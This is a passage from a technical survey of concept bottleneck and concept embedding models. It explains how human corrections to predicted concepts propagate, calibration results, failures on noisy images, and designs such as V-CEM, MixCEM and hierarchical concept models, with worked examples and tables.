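μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹(η′_S − μ_S).

The model still has to choose a logit to represent "yes". Koh and colleagues used a percentile of the training data, but a confident prediction may already be beyond that percentile, and the correction would push related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose the logit that makes the user's answer most likely, within a 99 per cent confidence region around the prediction. A higher logit always makes "yes" more likely, so for a single correction this logit is at the edge of the region, 2.58 standard deviations from the mean.

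For example, the logits for "yellow primary colour" and "yellow crown" might each have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. When the user confirms the primary colour, its logit rises by 2.58, and the crown's mean logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, from −1 to 1.06. If we ignore the spread around the mean, the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.27 to 0.74.

The rule can make a large change when a correction only confirms a confident prediction, which should change very little. If the primary colour had started with a logit of 5, or a probability above 99 per cent, confirming it would still raise the crown's logit by 2.06. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that SCBM accuracy on two image collections fell after the first few corrections, and attributes the drop to the way the model shifts the corrected logit.

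#### Extensions of the joint Gaussian

A covariance matrix for 112 concepts has 6,328 separate entries, and one for 892 concepts has 398,278. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) shortened training by freezing an existing scalar CBM and training only a module that predicts the covariance. This took about 12 minutes on CUB, compared with more than two hours for a full SCBM. Average accuracy along the intervention curve rose from 95.5 to 96.8 per cent. The full SCBM had about the same average but did better when only a few corrections had been made.

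*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) also includes unlabelled units in the joint Gaussian to make up for missing concepts. When a concept is corrected, the formula above also updates the unlabelled units correlated with it, whereas a correction in a hybrid CBM leaves the unlabelled units unchanged. The correlation should not be too strong, because a unit that only repeats a labelled concept adds no new information.

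Other methods link concepts without a Gaussian. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a small network to revise all the concept values after a correction, and also adds this network to IntCEM. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer specify the links as a graph, so that correcting "clothes" can adjust "tops".

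### Latent classes inside a CEM

The SCBM passes only yes-or-no values to its label predictor, so it loses the CEM's image-specific vectors. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced LC-CEM in November 2026. LC-CEM keeps the CEM's embeddings and label predictor and changes only the concept probabilities.

It assumes that each image belongs to one of K hidden groups, the latent classes, each with a typical combination of concepts. One might contain birds that are black all over, from several species. The network gives each image a weight πₖ for every latent class, and the weights add up to 1. If sⱼ is the CEM's score for concept j before the sigmoid, and bₖⱼ is a learned adjustment for latent class k, the concept's probability is

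pⱼ = Σₖ πₖ · σ(sⱼ + bₖⱼ).

The concepts are independent within each latent class. They become linked when the image's class is uncertain, because the value of one concept gives evidence about the class and therefore about the other concepts.

Suppose there are two latent classes, "all black" with weight 0.4 and "mixed colours" with weight 0.6.

| | All black | Mixed colours | Overall probability |
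|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| Black crown | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Black throat | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Weight after the user confirms a black crown | 0.86 | 0.14 | |
| Black throat afterwards | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The model multiplies each weight by the probability of the user's answer in that class, giving 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, which is exact under the model's assumptions. If both classes had given "black crown" the same probability, the answer would have affected only that concept.

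The new probabilities then mix the embeddings as in an ordinary CEM. With a linear label predictor, correcting concept i changes a label's score by

(cᵢ − pᵢ) · wᵢ·(cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ⁻) + Σⱼ (pⱼ′ − pⱼ) · wⱼ·(cⱼ⁺ − cⱼ⁻),

where the sum covers the other uncorrected concepts and pⱼ′ is the updated probability. The first term is the effect of a correction in a plain CEM, and the second is the contribution of the links. The effects of several corrections no longer simply add up, because each one changes the weights that the next one starts from. Their order still does not affect the final scores, since multiplying the weights in a different order gives the same result.

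### Calibration and response to corrections

Concept probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the concepts are present. Among concepts given a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent should be present. Calibration matters in a CEM because the probability sets the mixture of the two embeddings, and because users may rely on it to decide which concepts to check. If a wrong concept has a probability of 0.99, they may not check it.

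The expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions with similar probabilities, measuring the gap between the average probability and the share that are true in each group, and averaging the gaps. If a model gives ten concepts a probability of 0.9 and seven are true, the gap is 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the true value, 0 or 1. It is 0.25 in this example, and would have been 0.21 if the model had given the correct probability of 0.7.

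Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured both for five models on CUB, on a synthetic dataset and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object. The CEM did worst on both measures on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 its Brier score was 11.1, compared with 9.8 for the SCBM (scores multiplied by 100). The CEM also had the lowest concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the highest label accuracy, which the researchers took as a possible sign of leakage.

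The table gives later results from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, in per cent. The last three columns show label accuracy averaged over the whole intervention curve, with the concepts closest to a probability of 0.5 corrected first. The SCBM is the version with a covariance matrix for each image. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The concept labels for both datasets (892 concepts for CIFAR-100 and 143 for CIFAR-10) come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so a "correction" there sets the concept to CLIP's label.

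| | Calibration error, CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy, CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM, yes/no values | 2.42 | 5.17 | 4.16 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 45.2 |
| ECBM | 3.12 | 10.88 | 12.09 | 86.3 | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| SCBM | 1.79 | 2.35 | 1.67 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 48.5 |
| CEM | 3.13 | 7.51 | 6.96 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 44.3 |
| LC-CEM | 0.77 | 1.36 | 2.03 | 99.3 | 87.2 | 53.3 |

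LC-CEM cut the CEM's calibration error by at least 70 per cent on every dataset and raised average accuracy along the curve by 8 to 12 points. Before any corrections, it was 1.6 points more accurate than the CEM on CUB and 3.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, with no clear difference on CIFAR-100.

The calibration result is convincing, but the links probably help interventions less than the results suggest. Both papers trained the CEM without RandInt, the part of its training that teaches the label predictor to use corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues left it out so that no model in the comparison had special training for interventions. The lack of links between concepts cannot fully explain the CEM's low score, because the scalar CBM in the first row also has none and scored 8.5 points higher on CUB. Neither paper compared its method with IntCEM or with a CEM trained with RandInt.

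Training details also affect the comparison for LC-CBM, the scalar version. It beat the SCBM by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison, but it was trained with an extra penalty for wrong labels predicted from the true concept values. When the SCBM was trained with the same penalty, the lead shrank to 0.5 points.

CUB is also an unusually easy case for linked concepts. Each species has fixed concept values, so a few corrections can narrow down the species and thereby determine most of the other concepts. After five corrections, LC-CBM reached 96.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.5 for the SCBM and 76.8 for the scalar CBM without links. Each correction would reveal less about the other concepts in a task where individuals of the same class differ more.

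Links spread wrong answers as well as right ones. In a test on CUB that made one answer in five false, LC-CBM averaged 82.3 per cent along the curve, slightly below the 83.0 of the scalar CBM without links. A second version took the error rate ε into account by replacing each class's probability p of a "yes" with

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

In the example above, with ε = 0.2, confirming the black crown would raise the probability of a black throat to 0.66 instead of 0.80. An answer that conflicts with the others then has less effect on the weights. This version averaged 93.7 per cent, but it used the exact error rate, which a developer would have to estimate for real users.

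## Interventions on unfamiliar inputs

Corrections should be most valuable on inputs that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution inputs), because a person can often still recognise things in them that a network cannot. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give as examples a noisy but readable x-ray and a photograph of a chicken in flight. In April 2025, however, two groups reported that CEMs respond poorly to corrections on noisy inputs. Each group proposed a replacement that learns one vector for each concept state and uses it for all images.

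### Correct concepts, wrong labels

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on clean images, then added "salt and pepper" noise to the test images, which sets randomly chosen colour values to their maximum or minimum. Each pixel has three colour values, so changing 10 per cent of the values affects up to 27 per cent of the pixels. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the dataset's labels until every concept was correct.

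The table gives label accuracy, in per cent, on the incomplete version of AwA2, which has 50 kinds of animal and nine concepts.

| | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 76.3 | 69.6 | 15.4 | 69.6 |
| Hybrid CBM | 89.4 | 92.4 | 18.1 | 28.6 |
| CEM | 90.1 | 96.7 | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| IntCEM | 88.7 | 96.8 | 20.0 | 42.1 |

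Once a person has supplied the correct value of all nine concepts, the scalar CBM is equally accurate on noisy and clean images, because its bottleneck contains only those nine answers. With the same corrections, the CEM's accuracy falls by 61 points, from 27 points above the scalar CBM's on clean images to 34 points below it on noisy ones.

Interventions can also work poorly when no concepts are missing. The full set of AwA2 concepts determines the animal, yet a fully corrected CEM reached only 44.8 per cent accuracy on noisy images. With all 112 bird concepts it reached 96.1 per cent, so the damage varies a lot between tasks.

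### Leakage poisoning

On an unfamiliar input, the extra information in a CEM's embeddings can become unlike anything in the training data, and correcting a concept does not remove it from the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this failure leakage poisoning. The unlabelled units of a hybrid CBM cause the same problem.

In the reptile example, a user who confirms "four legs" on a clear photograph of a lizard selects the active embedding (2, 0). With weights (1, −1), this adds 2 to the reptile score. If noise changes the embedding to (−1, 3), the same correct answer subtracts 4 from the score.

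The researchers also plotted the bottlenecks of clean and noisy bird images with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat map. The CEM's bottlenecks formed separate groups for clean and noisy images, even after every concept was correct. t-SNE can distort distances, so the accuracy figures are stronger evidence.

Correcting a concept can also do harm on familiar inputs if the extra information stays fixed. Verghese and colleagues proved that for any concept error rate between 0 and 0.5, there is a data source and a model for which replacing the predicted concept with the true one raises the expected loss. The increase can be arbitrarily large. A possible explanation is that the label predictor learned from predicted concepts together with the extra information, so a correction may create a combination of the two that was rare or absent in training.

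Sometimes the embeddings contain useful information about an unfamiliar input, but the label predictor does not use it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested CEMs on synthetic images of robots with foot types that were not in the training data. All the foot-shape concepts were false for these robots. A simple classifier could still tell pointed feet from flat ones using the embeddings, but the difference had little effect on the CEM's label score.

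### A lower bound on accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrected models, which they call bounded intervenability. For any test data and any set S of corrected concepts, it requires

accuracy after correcting S ≥ accuracy of the best classifier that receives only the true values of S.

The best possible classifier of this kind is called a Bayes classifier. In the reptile task, the two concept values alone allow 50 per cent accuracy, so a fully corrected model should be at least that accurate, however noisy the photographs are.

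Interventions are usually judged by how much they improve a model, rather than by how close they bring it to the bound. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines intervenability as the average label loss before an intervention minus the loss after it. A model can improve a lot by that measure and still perform poorly. On incomplete AwA2, full correction raised the CEM's accuracy on noisy images by 18 points, but left it 41 points below the estimated bound of 76.4 per cent.

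A model could satisfy the bound by ignoring the image and using only the supplied concepts. The researchers therefore also ask for "completeness-agnosticism", meaning that a model should be about equally accurate whichever concepts its training data include. The two goals conflict because noise can corrupt the same image information that makes up for missing concepts.

Training a separate classifier for every possible set of concepts would be impractical, so the researchers trained one small network on the true concept values, replacing each value with 0.5, meaning "unknown", with probability 0.25. Their estimate of the bound is probably too low when a person has supplied only a few concepts. With 112 concepts, training hides about 28 at a time and almost never hides 90, which is roughly how many remain unknown after a person has corrected a fifth of them. A model can therefore pass the estimated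 bound more easily than the true one early in an intervention curve.

### V-CEM: replacing the embedding with a learned mean

De Santis and colleagues designed the variational concept embedding model (V-CEM) so that a correction removes the corrected concept's dependence on the input. The model assumes that a concept's embedding e should depend only on whether the concept is true:

p(e | c = 1) = N(μ⁺, I)  and  p(e | c = 0) = N(μ⁻, I).

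This distribution is the prior. Its two means, μ⁺ and μ⁻, are learned vectors that do not depend on the input, and its covariance I gives every number in the embedding a variance of 1.

To use details of the input as well, the network computes a second distribution, the approximate posterior, from the input x and the concept c:

q(e | x, c) = N(μ̂(x, c), diag(v(x, c))).

Here μ̂ is the centre for this input and v gives the variances. During training, the model draws one embedding per concept from this distribution and passes the embeddings to the label predictor.

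The training objective has three terms:

L = L_concept / k + λ_t · L_task + λ_p · L_prior.

The concept and label terms are the usual cross-entropies, with the concept term averaged over the k concepts. The third term is the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. For one concept it equals

½[‖μ̂ − μ‖² + Σ(v − 1 − ln v)],

where μ is μ⁺ for a true concept and μ⁻ for a false one, and the sum runs over the numbers in the embedding. Suppose μ⁺ for "four legs" is (2, 0) and all variances are 1. A lizard whose posterior is centred at (2.5, 0.5) adds 0.25 to the penalty, while one centred at (4, 2) adds 4. Small differences between animals are cheap, but large ones are costly.

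When a user corrects a concept, V-CEM replaces the concept's embedding with a mean, μ⁺ or μ⁻, that is the same for every input. ProbCBM also inserts a vector that doesn't depend on the input, but its training pulls every distribution towards a standard normal, whatever the concept's value. V-CEM pulls each distribution towards the mean that a correction would insert. It also uses RandInt, which inserts the means during training with probability 0.25 so that the label predictor learns to work with them.

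When the weight λ_p is zero, nothing keeps the embeddings close to the means, and the model behaves like a CEM. When it is very large, the embeddings can carry little information beyond the concept values, as in a scalar CBM. De Santis and colleagues found that higher values made predictions on noisy data more responsive to corrections but lowered accuracy on ordinary data. They chose λ_p = 0.05 and λ_t = 0.1.

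#### Tests with random noise

The researchers blended each input with random noise:

x̃ = (1 − θ)x + θε,

where each number in ε comes from a standard normal distribution. At θ = 0 the input is unchanged, and at θ = 1 only noise remains. They used two handwritten-digit tasks, a CelebA task with seven facial attributes as concepts, and two collections of reviews, one of restaurants and one of films. Random numbers cannot be added to words, so for the reviews x must be the vector that a language model computed from the text.

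As noise increased, corrections barely helped the CEM. V-CEM responded better to corrections than the CEM on all five tasks, and about as well as the scalar CBMs. It also matched the CEM's accuracy on ordinary data. V-CEM responded better than ProbCBM on every task except the film reviews, but that comparison is uneven because the ProbCBM in these tests was only 27 per cent accurate at adding two digits even without noise. The paper plots the noise results as curves without giving exact values.

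These tests corrected only concepts that the model predicted wrongly. A concept that it predicted correctly from a noisy input kept the embedding computed from that input, even at the highest correction rate. V-CEM can therefore still pass noise to the label predictor through uncorrected concepts.

De Santis and colleagues attribute V-CEM's response to how tightly the embeddings cluster. For each concept, they divide the embeddings into two groups by predicted value and compare a, the average distance within a group, with b, the average distance to the other group. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over both groups and all concepts. For example, a = 1 and b = 3 give 0.67. V-CEM scored 0.98 and 0.85 on the digit tasks, while the CEM scored 0.65 on both. The scores were closer on CelebA, at 0.41 for V-CEM and 0.32 for the CEM.

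Tight clusters should make interventions more effective because the inserted mean then resembles the embeddings the label predictor was trained on. But clustering does not fully explain how well a model responds to corrections. On film reviews, ProbCBM responded better than V-CEM despite its lower clustering score (0.50 versus 0.67).

De Santis and colleagues note that they tested only random noise and that V-CEM cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. Like ProbCBM, V-CEM also has the same accuracy limit as a scalar CBM on clear images when every concept is corrected. The tests on clean data did not reach that limit because most concept predictions were already correct and kept their original embeddings.

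### MixCEM: adding image details only when the model is confident

The mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM) splits each embedding into a part that is the same for every image and a part computed from the image. Each concept has two global embeddings, c̄⁺ and c̄⁻, for true and false. The network also computes two residuals, r⁺(x) and r⁻(x), each with one linear layer on top of the backbone. The embeddings are

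c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)  and  c⁻ = c̄⁻ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁻(x).

The model then mixes them and predicts the label as a CEM does. It computes the concept probability p from the global embeddings and the full residuals, using one scoring function for all concepts.

H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy H(p) is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is one half. The factor 1 − H(p) scales the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose this factor because concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images than on clean ones. At p = 0.99 the entropy is 0.08 and 92 per cent of the residual is kept, while at p = 0.6 the entropy is 0.97 and only 3 per cent is kept.

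#### The gate during a correction

When a person corrects a concept, the published method replaces p with the true value only in the mixture of the two embeddings, which implies that the gate still uses the model's own prediction. If the gate used the corrected value, 0 or 1, the entropy would be zero and every correction would let the whole residual through, including its noise.

Suppose the global active embedding for "four legs" is (1.5, 1), and the active residual is (0.5, −1) for a lizard and (−0.5, 1) for a frog. With the gate fully open, adding each residual to the global embedding gives (2, 0) for the lizard and (1, 2) for the frog, the same embeddings as in the CEM example. The table shows what the concept contributes to the reptile score, with weights (1, −1), after a user confirms that the animal has four legs.

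| Model's prediction before the correction | Gate | Lizard | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.88 | −0.88 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

When the model is confident, a correction preserves most of the difference between the two animals. At 0.6, both scores are close to 0.5, which is what the global embedding contributes alone. A residual corrupted by noise would therefore do little damage. But if the image was clear and the legs were just hidden behind grass, the gate would also discard useful information.

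The gate responds to uncertainty, which is an imperfect sign that an input is unfamiliar. It therefore works less well on confident mistakes, which people most need to correct. If noise makes the model predict with 99 per cent confidence that a lizard has no legs, 92 per cent of the corrupted residual remains after a user corrects the prediction.

#### A scalar CBM inside the model

With a linear label predictor, the score for a label separates into two parts:

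s = [b + Σᵢ wᵢ·c̄ᵢ⁻ + Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ·(c̄ᵢ⁺ − c̄ᵢ⁻)] + Σᵢ gᵢ wᵢ·[pᵢrᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ)rᵢ⁻(x)],

where gᵢ is the gate for concept i. The first bracket is a scalar CBM, since each concept has a fixed weight, wᵢ·(c̄ᵢ⁺ − c̄ᵢ⁻), for every image. The remaining sum adds details of the image. If all the gates close, only the scalar CBM remains.

Training makes sure that this inner model is useful on its own. The objective is

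L = L_task(y, f(g(x))) + λ_c · L_concept + λ_prior · L_task(y, f(c̄)).

The last term, the prior error, penalises wrong label predictions when the bottleneck c̄ contains only global embeddings, selected by the true concept values. In effect, this is independent training for the inner scalar CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper on leakage turns this term into a more general loss.

The inner model is also linear, so it cannot solve a task such as XOR even when every concept is correct. MixCEM would need its residuals for such a task, and would probably miss the bound if noise closed the gates. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) later tested corrections on noisy inputs in regression tasks, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The effect of these corrections depended on the kind of formula the label predictor could use and how many formulas it combined.

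#### Dropout and calibration

During training, MixCEM randomly sets residuals to zero so that the label predictor learns to work without them. The probability of removal ranged from 0.1 on incomplete CUB to 0.9 on CelebA. To classify an image, the trained model draws 50 versions of the bottleneck with different residuals missing and averages their label predictions. This adds little time, taking 1.50 milliseconds per bird image compared with 1.44 for a CEM. Each training pass through the CUB data takes about 50 seconds, compared with 30 for a CEM and 54 for IntCEM.

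The gate works only if the model is uncertain when it should be, and neural networks are often too confident. After training, the researchers therefore apply Platt scaling, which replaces each concept's logit z with az + b. They fit a and b to validation data and leave the rest of the model unchanged. For example, a logit of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the logit falls to 2.3, the probability to 0.91 and the gate's value from 0.92 to 0.56.

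Calibration helped most on noisy images from incomplete CUB and AwA2, but it made CelebA results worse, so the final CelebA model did not use it. Since the validation images are clean, calibration cannot guarantee suitable probabilities on noisy images.

In tests on incomplete CUB with a quarter of the training data, the prior error mattered more than dropout. Giving it a low weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Changing the dropout probability had little effect unless the model removed every residual, although dropout clearly helped on CelebA. RandInt, which MixCEM also uses, improved MixCEM much less than it had improved the original CEM. Corrections still worked well when the researchers removed the concept penalty. The prior error also uses the true concept labels, so the label predictor can learn from it what each correction means even if the model predicts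 the concepts poorly.

### MixCEM's results on noisy images

The table shows label accuracy in per cent after every concept is corrected, with up to 10 per cent of the colour values corrupted. The last row is the researchers' estimate of the bound.

| | CUB | CUB, incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2, incomplete | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 98.0 | 79.6 | 99.5 | 69.6 | 89.3 | 40.2 |
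| ProbCBM | 100.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 | 75.6 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| CEM | 96.1 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 35.5 | 75.3 | 11.8 |
| IntCEM | 99.7 | 78.0 | 64.7 | 42.1 | 82.9 | 33.2 |
| MixCEM | 99.9 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 62.5 |
| Best classifier from concepts | 100.0 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 91.3 | 54.8 |

The paper highlights incomplete AwA2, where MixCEM led the CEM by about 48 points and IntCEM by about 41. Its lead over the CEM was larger on the complete version, at 55 points. On incomplete AwA2, MixCEM also exceeded the estimated bound by 7 points, so it must have used some reliable information from the noisy images in addition to the nine concepts.

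MixCEM's advantage after full correction is much smaller over ProbCBM, whose anchors are immune to noise. ProbCBM did at least as well as MixCEM on four of the six tasks and trailed on the two incomplete animal tasks, by 2.6 and 8.2 points. MixCEM's lead was larger when a person corrected only some of the concepts. With 40 per cent of the concept groups corrected on noisy CUB images, MixCEM reached 90.8 per cent, against 64.4 for ProbCBM and 68.3 for the CEM.

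Without corrections, MixCEM's advantage over the CEM depends on the task and the amount of noise. On incomplete CUB with 5 per cent noise, MixCEM was 29.69 per cent accurate and the CEM was 24.08 per cent accurate. Above 10 per cent noise, the two were about equally accurate. On both versions of AwA2, the uncorrected CEM was slightly more accurate than MixCEM at 10 per cent noise.

#### Where MixCEM misses the bound

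On noisy CIFAR-10 images, MixCEM fell below the estimated bound as soon as corrections began. With a fifth of the concepts corrected, it was 48.8 per cent accurate, compared with 63.9 per cent for the classifier that received only those concepts. The scalar CBM also fell below the bound, but was more accurate than MixCEM at every reported stage.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the failure to concepts that are hard to learn because their CIFAR-10 labels come from CLIP and contain mistakes. This explanation is plausible and points to a cause other than leakage. A partly corrected model still uses its own predictions for the remaining concepts, and noise can make those predictions wrong. The comparison classifier receives 0.5 for each of those concepts and can treat them as unknown. A scalar CBM can therefore miss the bound in the middle of an intervention curve even though full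 correction removes all the noise.

The paper also describes a short failure on CelebA. In its table, MixCEM scores below the estimated bound with 40, 60 and 80 per cent of concepts corrected, by as much as 8.5 points, and above it with all six corrected. But the estimate is too low. A fully corrected ProbCBM receives no information from the image, so it cannot beat the best classifier that uses the same six concepts, yet it scored 63.0 per cent against an estimated bound of 54.8. The true bound must be close to 63 or higher, so MixCEM's 62.5 per cent does not show that it extracted anything useful from the noisy faces.

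The paper also reports that MixCEM has the largest area under the intervention curve on every task, but its detailed results include exceptions. On noisy images, the scalar CBM had a larger area on CIFAR-10 (71.3 against MixCEM's 68.5), and ProbCBM had a slightly larger one on CelebA (32.6 against 32.0).

### Backgrounds and other changes

A clear image can still be unfamiliar to a model. The TravelingBirds dataset places each CUB bird on a new background, with one kind of background for each species in the training images. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for instance, always appear on aircraft carriers in training but in saunas at test time. A model that has learned to identify the species by the aircraft carrier will then make mistakes.

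With an incomplete concept set, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models on both familiar and changed backgrounds. After every concept was corrected, it led IntCEM by more than 10 points on changed backgrounds. With the complete set of 112 concepts, ProbCBM, the scalar CBM and the hybrid CBM did better than MixCEM on changed backgrounds before any corrections.

The researchers suggest that representations shared by all images force a model to rely less on the background. The hybrid's result does not fit this explanation well, since its unlabelled units can freely carry background information. MixCEM's gate may also help less with new backgrounds than with noise. The model may stay confident about a bird's beak or wings when the background changes, and if it does, the gate lets the residual through.

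Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found similar advantages for MixCEM when they blurred, rotated, rescaled or shrank images from CUB and AwA2. When they shrank images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM outperformed the CEM and IntCEM by up to about 20 points.

In another experiment, the models learned from images of 11 handwritten digits to judge whether the sum was more than a quarter of the largest possible sum. The concepts identified only five of the digits. At test time, photographs of house numbers replaced the handwriting. With all the concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's, 7 higher than IntCEM's and 3 higher than ProbCBM's. The CEM was hard to train on this task, so the change of images accounts for only part of its large deficit.

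### Choosing which concepts to correct

MixIntCEM combines MixCEM's embeddings with IntCEM's training, including the policy that selects the next concept to correct. The researchers tested it on the complete and incomplete versions of CUB and did not tune its settings separately.

With random corrections, MixIntCEM did almost exactly as well as MixCEM on both clean and noisy images. IntCEM's extra training therefore did not help MixCEM with random corrections, although it does help an ordinary CEM. The prior error already trains the model to predict correct labels after full correction, so IntCEM's training may have less to add. The learned policy did help, and with it MixIntCEM had the best intervention curves on noisy images of all the models compared. IntCEM with its own policy was better only on clean images with the complete concept set.

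### What each design gives up

Neither paper tested the other's model, and they used different tasks and kinds of noise, so their results do not show whether V-CEM or MixCEM is better. Correcting a concept in V-CEM removes all the noise from its embedding, but if the image is clear, it also removes all the useful information the embedding held about that image. MixCEM keeps much of that information when the model is confident, but it may also keep corrupted information when the model is confident and wrong. MixCEM's gate also reduces the influence of uncorrected concepts, whereas V-CEM has no such protection after training.

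MixCEM does not fully recover the information it loses to noise. With every concept corrected, its accuracy on incomplete AwA2 was 98.5 per cent on clean images and 83.7 per cent on noisy ones.

Both designs also need a person who can still recognise the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that if the expert can't read an image either, nobody can correct the predicted concepts, and that MixCEM may not block all the harmful information by itself. Their experiments avoid the first problem because the dataset's labels supply the colour of a bird's tail even when noise or a leaf covers it.

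## Finding finer concepts inside the embeddings

The 2022 plots showed birds of one species lying close together within the cluster for "has white wings", so a concept's embeddings have structure that its label does not describe. Hierarchical concept embedding models (HiCEMs), introduced in February 2026, are meant to turn that structure into named concepts. A CEM first learns a few broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables". The developer then searches the CEM's embeddings for finer concepts, such as "contains onions", and trains a second model on both the broad and the finer concepts.

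One test task shows that a CEM's embeddings can hold finer information than the concept labels. Each picture has two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the label is their sum. The only two labelled concepts are whether each digit is greater than 3. If all digits are equally common, a model that knew only the true values of these concepts could reach at most 27 per cent accuracy. When both digits are greater than 3, for instance, the best guess is 10, which is right for three of the nine possible pairs. A CEM trained on these two concepts reached 92 per cent, so its embeddings must distinguish a 4 from a 6.

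### From embeddings to new labels

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik made a first attempt in *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* (2024). They grouped a concept's embeddings into 25 clusters, treated the largest cluster as a new concept and trained a new CEM from scratch. They repeated this until they had ten new concepts, which took about 14 hours on a small animal task. Correcting the discovered concepts barely improved the label predictions and sometimes made them worse.

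The same researchers replaced this procedure with Concept Splitting in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*. For the concept "first digit is greater than 3", it works as follows:

1. Run the trained CEM on every training picture and save the concept's mixed embedding and its probability.
2. Separate the embeddings with a probability above one half from the rest. Without this step, the search would probably rediscover the original concept, because its presence or absence is the main difference between the embeddings.
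3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group. This is a network that converts a vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Each position in the list is a feature.
4. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no label. Pictures that activate the feature have the new sub-concept, and all others, including those in the other group, do not.

The first group can yield positive sub-concepts, which are true only when the parent is true. In this example, they would be "first digit is 4", "first digit is 5" and "first digit is 6". The second group can yield negative sub-concepts, which are true only when the parent is false, such as "first digit is 0".

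The researchers acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to mean anything to a person. The autoencoder has 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active at a time, while each embedding has only 16 numbers. The autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the embeddings well using features that no one would recognise.

### Matching features to human concepts

A person can interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. For the tests, the researchers automated this with a concept bank, a list of finer concepts whose labels they had withheld from the CEM. They assigned each bank concept to the feature that matched it best, if the AUC was above 0.7.

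For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of the share of true cases it detects and the share of false cases it rejects. A feature active on half the pictures with onions and a tenth of those without has an AUC of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7.

That threshold is low, because the parent concept alone can pass it. Suppose a feature for "first digit is 6" were active whenever the digit was greater than 3. It would detect every 6 and reject four of the other six digits, for an AUC of (1 + 4/6)/2 = 0.83. Using the parent's value or its opposite for each of the seven digits gives an average AUC of 0.79. A discovered digit concept therefore needs to beat 0.79, rather than 0.5, to show that it adds anything to the parent.

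The matching also uses labels that a real developer would not have. The researchers discarded every feature without a match before training the HiCEM, so their results cover only the matched features. Without a concept bank, a person would have to choose from thousands of features by eye.

### How sub-concepts build the parent's embeddings

A HiCEM first computes two preliminary vectors for each parent concept, as a CEM does. The positive sub-concepts module takes the first vector and applies one small layer per sub-concept, giving c₄, c₅ and c₆ in the digit example. A shared scoring function gives each one a probability. The parent's active embedding is their weighted sum:

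c⁺ = p₄c₄ + p₅c₅ + p₆c₆.

The negative module builds the inactive embedding in the same way from the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The parent's probability also comes from its sub-concepts:

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the positive sub-concepts and p⁻ the highest among the negative ones. The model then mixes the two embeddings as a CEM does and passes only this mixture to the label predictor.

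Suppose a smudged 6 gives p₆ = 0.6, p₅ = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.4, with the other probabilities at zero. The parent's probability is ½(0.6 + 1 − 0.4) = 0.6. Suppose the linear predictor's weights for one label give c₆ a score of 3, c₅ a score of 1 and c₀ a score of −2. The table shows the effect of different corrections.

| User's answer | Parent's probability | Mixture | Contribution to the label's score |
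|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.36c₆ + 0.12c₅ + 0.16c₀ | 0.88 |
| "Greater than 3": yes | 1 | 0.6c₆ + 0.2c₅ | 2.00 |
| "Is 6": yes | 1 | c₆ | 3.00 |
| "Is 6": no | 0.4 | 0.08c₅ + 0.24c₀ | −0.40 |

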